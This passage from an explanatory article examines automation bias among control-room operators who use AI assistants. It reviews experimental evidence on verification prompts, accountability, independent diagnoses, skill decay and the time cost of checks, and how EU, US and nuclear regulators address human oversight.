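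Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a plant that asked its operators which of the two to use might pick the weaker one. For the tank, a question about assumptions could be "What else must be true if the vent is leaking?" One answer is that nitrogen must still be flowing in, which the operator can check in seconds.

Methods that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A plant should therefore try a question on its own crews before adding it to every diagnosis.

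### Warnings, colleagues and accountability

In Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, telling people to verify had almost no effect, and a second crew member did not help either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later repeated the test with professional aircrews and found that a second pilot, training about automation bias and prompts to verify also made no difference.

Warnings may still help in simpler tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 175 students classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased. According to its full title, a warning about AI error made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The students judged only one image at a time, whereas an operator has to remember the warning while starting a pump and answering the radio.

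Better evidence supports accountability. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The evidence from professionals is less clear. In the 1998 cockpit experiment, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals take responsibility seriously enough that telling them they are accountable adds little, or perhaps careful pilots are more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

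A control room could hold operators accountable through ordinary conversation. Once a week, an operator could take five minutes to explain a diagnosis to a colleague, including which reading would have changed their mind. The colleague should choose the diagnosis at random, after the event, so that operators can't prepare just one. A supervisor who praises quick fixes and never asks how operators reached them holds operators accountable for speed instead.

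A second operator can also diagnose the fault from raw readings, without seeing the assistant's summary. If that diagnosis differs from the one reached with the assistant, both operators have a reason to look again. When two people read the same wrong diagnosis, they start with the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has checked it. The benefit of separate diagnoses is an inference from the failed crew experiments. The arrangement also takes a second person's time, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

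### Regular work without the assistant

Periods without the assistant give operators practice at choosing which readings to check and working out causes. They are the most direct response to skill decay, but they expose the plant to mistakes that the assistant would have prevented. If a crew handles 50 faults a year and works unaided on one shift in ten, it will diagnose about five a year without the assistant. If it gets 9 percent of those wrong, as the unaided AutoCAMS participants did, it will make about one extra wrong diagnosis every two years.

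The plant can reduce this risk by keeping the assistant running but showing its output only to a supervisor outside the crew. The supervisor lets the crew work on the fault and intervenes only if they are about to do something dangerous.

Five faults a year give operators little practice, and most will be familiar. Simulator sessions can add practice on rare and severe faults. Part-time practice may have limited benefit, though, since detection fell in the Polish colonoscopy study even though the doctors still did many examinations without AI.

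Announcing in advance that a shift will run without the AI assistant makes it safer, but operators will then be more alert than usual. The shift preserves their ability to diagnose problems without help, but they may go back to accepting the assistant's summaries unchecked the next morning.

### How a required check becomes a reflex

Plants often respond to a missed fault by adding a compulsory check. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty plotted its position every hour, but the plots didn't reveal the error because they relied on the faulty GPS receiver. A required reading therefore has to come from a different instrument, preferably one the assistant doesn't use.

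Independent readings can become routine as well. If an operator must open the nitrogen trend and tick a box before accepting any diagnosis of the tank, and the trend confirms the assistant nearly every time, the operator learns what it usually looks like. After some months, the operator can complete the check while thinking about something else. The operator may then no longer notice that the flow is zero, even though the computer records a verification rate of 100 percent. Something similar happened to some AutoCAMS participants within hours.

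*AutoGraph* (2025) describes a formal check that seemed to work in short sessions. Six graduate students carried out emergency tasks in a full-scope simulator of a Chinese reactor, using a two-step verification card, a common tool for preventing errors in nuclear plants. None left out a required step. But every student had the card, so there was no comparison to show whether it prevented omissions, and sessions of 20 to 40 minutes can't show whether it would still work after a year of use.

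A plant can make reflexive confirmation less likely by asking a question that the operator can't answer without reading the instrument. "What is the nitrogen flow?" is better than "Have you checked the nitrogen flow?", especially if the operator must answer before the assistant displays the value. The plant could also vary which reading it asks for. Operators will probably stay attentive longer if their checks sometimes find a problem. This is another reason to concentrate checks on uncertain statements, and a possible benefit of seeded faults.

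Flight Safety Foundation guidance tells pilots who doubt the aircraft's flight path or speed control not to reprogram the automation, but to fly with simpler guidance or by hand using raw data until they have time to sort out the problem. This rule avoids useless checks, but it only helps once someone has a doubt, and an AI assistant's fluent but mistaken summary may never raise one.

Operators also need enough time to check. If an assistant writes six statements every half hour, it produces 144 in a 12-hour shift. At a minute each, checking them all would take almost two and a half hours. If 20 are serious and the operator checks those plus one in ten of the rest, the work takes about 32 minutes. A company that installs an assistant to cut a crew from three people to two should count this time before it decides. People in the 1993 flight simulation monitored well when they had nothing else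 to do, so spare time probably improves checking more than another reminder would.

### When a check does more harm than good

An assistant may well prevent more errors than it causes. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which 32 graduate students chose procedures for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 percent. In the clinicians' trial, those who gave their own view before seeing the AI's analysis then improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

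Assistants can also give operators time they didn't have before. Payne (2026), in *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*, reports that in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes before they happened. The figure comes from the company and doesn't include how often the software predicted incidents that never happened. If operators had to give their own view first, and took 92 seconds as the clinicians did, they would use 15 to 31 percent of that warning time.

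When seconds matter, a forced check can do more harm than good. Suppose, using the icing figures, that an aid is wrong in one encounter out of 1,000. Pilots would stall in about 300 of the encounters without the aid and about 181 with it. A perfect check would lower the chance of a stall in the one encounter where the aid is wrong from 89 to 18 percent, preventing 0.71 stalls on average. If the delay raised the chance of a stall in the other 999 encounters by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would cause about one extra stall, more than the check prevents.

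Some engineers would put all the effort into making the assistant more accurate. Cutting its errors by 90 percent has about the same effect as persuading operators to catch 90 percent of them, and takes none of their time. This argument is strong for common faults, because developers can test the software on them thousands of times. It is weaker for unfamiliar faults, where the software has little to learn from and wrong advice harmed pilots' performance most.

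Delay matters much less in the solvent tank, where the crew has hours. An operator can easily spare two minutes to check the nitrogen flow, and may avoid taking apart a working vent valve. Forced checks therefore suit slow faults with serious consequences and actions that are hard to undo. In an emergency, the operator can first take a safe step that works for several possible causes, such as opening a backup nitrogen supply, and check the diagnosis afterwards. Automatic protection should handle faults that develop too fast for the operator to take that first step.

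### What laws and regulators require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of an AI system. It requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

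These duties do not yet apply to control rooms. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

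Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. It does not list chemical plants, although separate rules for products such as machinery may cover some of their equipment. A supplier might also argue that an assistant that only writes summaries is not a safety component, even if operators rely on it to find dangerous faults.

Article 14 does not set a minimum verification rate or require a plant to show that its operators catch wrong advice. A supplier could add a warning about automation bias and a training module, then claim to have made operators aware of the bias. The experiments with the word "Verify" and with professional aircrews suggest that these measures would change little. A regulator could ask for stronger evidence, such as the share of planted errors that crews caught in a simulator while using the assistant.

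In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that people who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they leave responsibility for safety with humans. The guidance addresses the problem in control rooms more directly than the AI Act does, but it is voluntary, and the agencies do not ask plants to measure how often operators check.

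Nuclear regulators are best equipped to collect such evidence. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published non-binding considerations for AI in nuclear applications, which cover human factors. US rules have long required licensed operators to pass regular simulator tests. The NRC has also gathered data on licensed operators from controlled experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and from simulator training records, partly to learn more about errors of commission. Neither the tests nor the data collection was designed for AI assistants, but an examiner could add one wrong summary to an existing test with little extra work.

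Electricity grids have a more immediate need for such tests. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* reports that grid companies already use AI tools that give operators recommendations, such as GridOptions at TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of the German one. In North America, reliability standards require grid operators to be certified and trained. These requirements predate such assistants, and a certificate shows what an operator knew at the time of the exam, so it doesn't show whether the operator still checks the assistant's advice.

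Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has focused on who takes part in introducing AI. Lootz's presentation *Arbeidstakermedvirkning i utvikling og bruk av KI* describes a September 2025 meeting where Havtil and the national labour inspectorate discussed workers' weak participation in developing and using AI. Participation is not evidence that operators keep checking, but operators know which readings they rely on late in a night shift and which required checks they already complete without looking.
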